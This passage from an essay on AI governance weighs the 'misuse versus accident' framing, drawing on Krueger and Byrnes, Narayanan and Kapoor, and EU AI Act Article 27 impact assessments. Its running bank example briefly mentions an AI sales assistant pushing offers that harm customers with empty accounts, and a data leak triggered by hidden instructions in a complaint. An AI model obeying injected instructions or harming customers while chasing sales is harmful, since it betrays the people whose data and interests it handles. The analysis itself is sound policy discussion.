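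Standards work best when people can trace the harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and they cite safety as one reason. People have blamed social media feeds for many social problems, but researchers still dispute how much the feeds are responsible, and regulators have been slow to act. A feed that keeps people watching is working as designed, so nobody can identify a fault that a standard should have prevented.

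The usual remedy for side effects like these is an impact assessment, in which a deployer works out who might suffer before it starts using a system. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require one from public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems, including banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness. These deployers will have to describe which groups the system could affect, how it could harm them and what they will do if the harm occurs.

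Such an assessment might have caught the problem with the bank's loans, because someone would have had to ask what happens to customers with empty accounts if the assistant keeps whichever offers sell best. But the bank could argue that Article 27 didn't cover the assistant, because it was choosing whom to sell to, not judging who could repay. The company could do an assessment voluntarily, but a sales director with a target to meet has little reason to ask for one.

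### The case for keeping the labels

The best reason to keep the distinction between misuse and accident is that different people have to act in each case. A commenter on Krueger's post compared AI with guns. If an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, film sets need better safety procedures. School shootings call for better laws and security, and the use of guns in war calls for better relations between countries. Calling all of these "gun deaths" would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns. He allowed that the distinction may be useful in some very limited contexts, but said he had found it counterproductive every time he could remember seeing it in writing.

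Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction for a different reason. In his experience, people new to the subject assume that AI is dangerous only because villains might use it, even after he has repeatedly told them he means something else. He needs a way to say that an AI system could do terrible harm that its makers never wanted. But he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse don't cover everything. If two countries' AI systems wiped out humanity while fighting a war, he wouldn't necessarily call that either one.

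Krueger's added clarification narrows the dispute, because he says he mainly objects to treating "misuse" and "accident" as a dichotomy. The bank's leak shows why that matters, because the police, the software company and the bank all need to act. If the bank's managers call the leak "misuse" and leave it to the police, the next complaint with hidden instructions will probably cause another leak.
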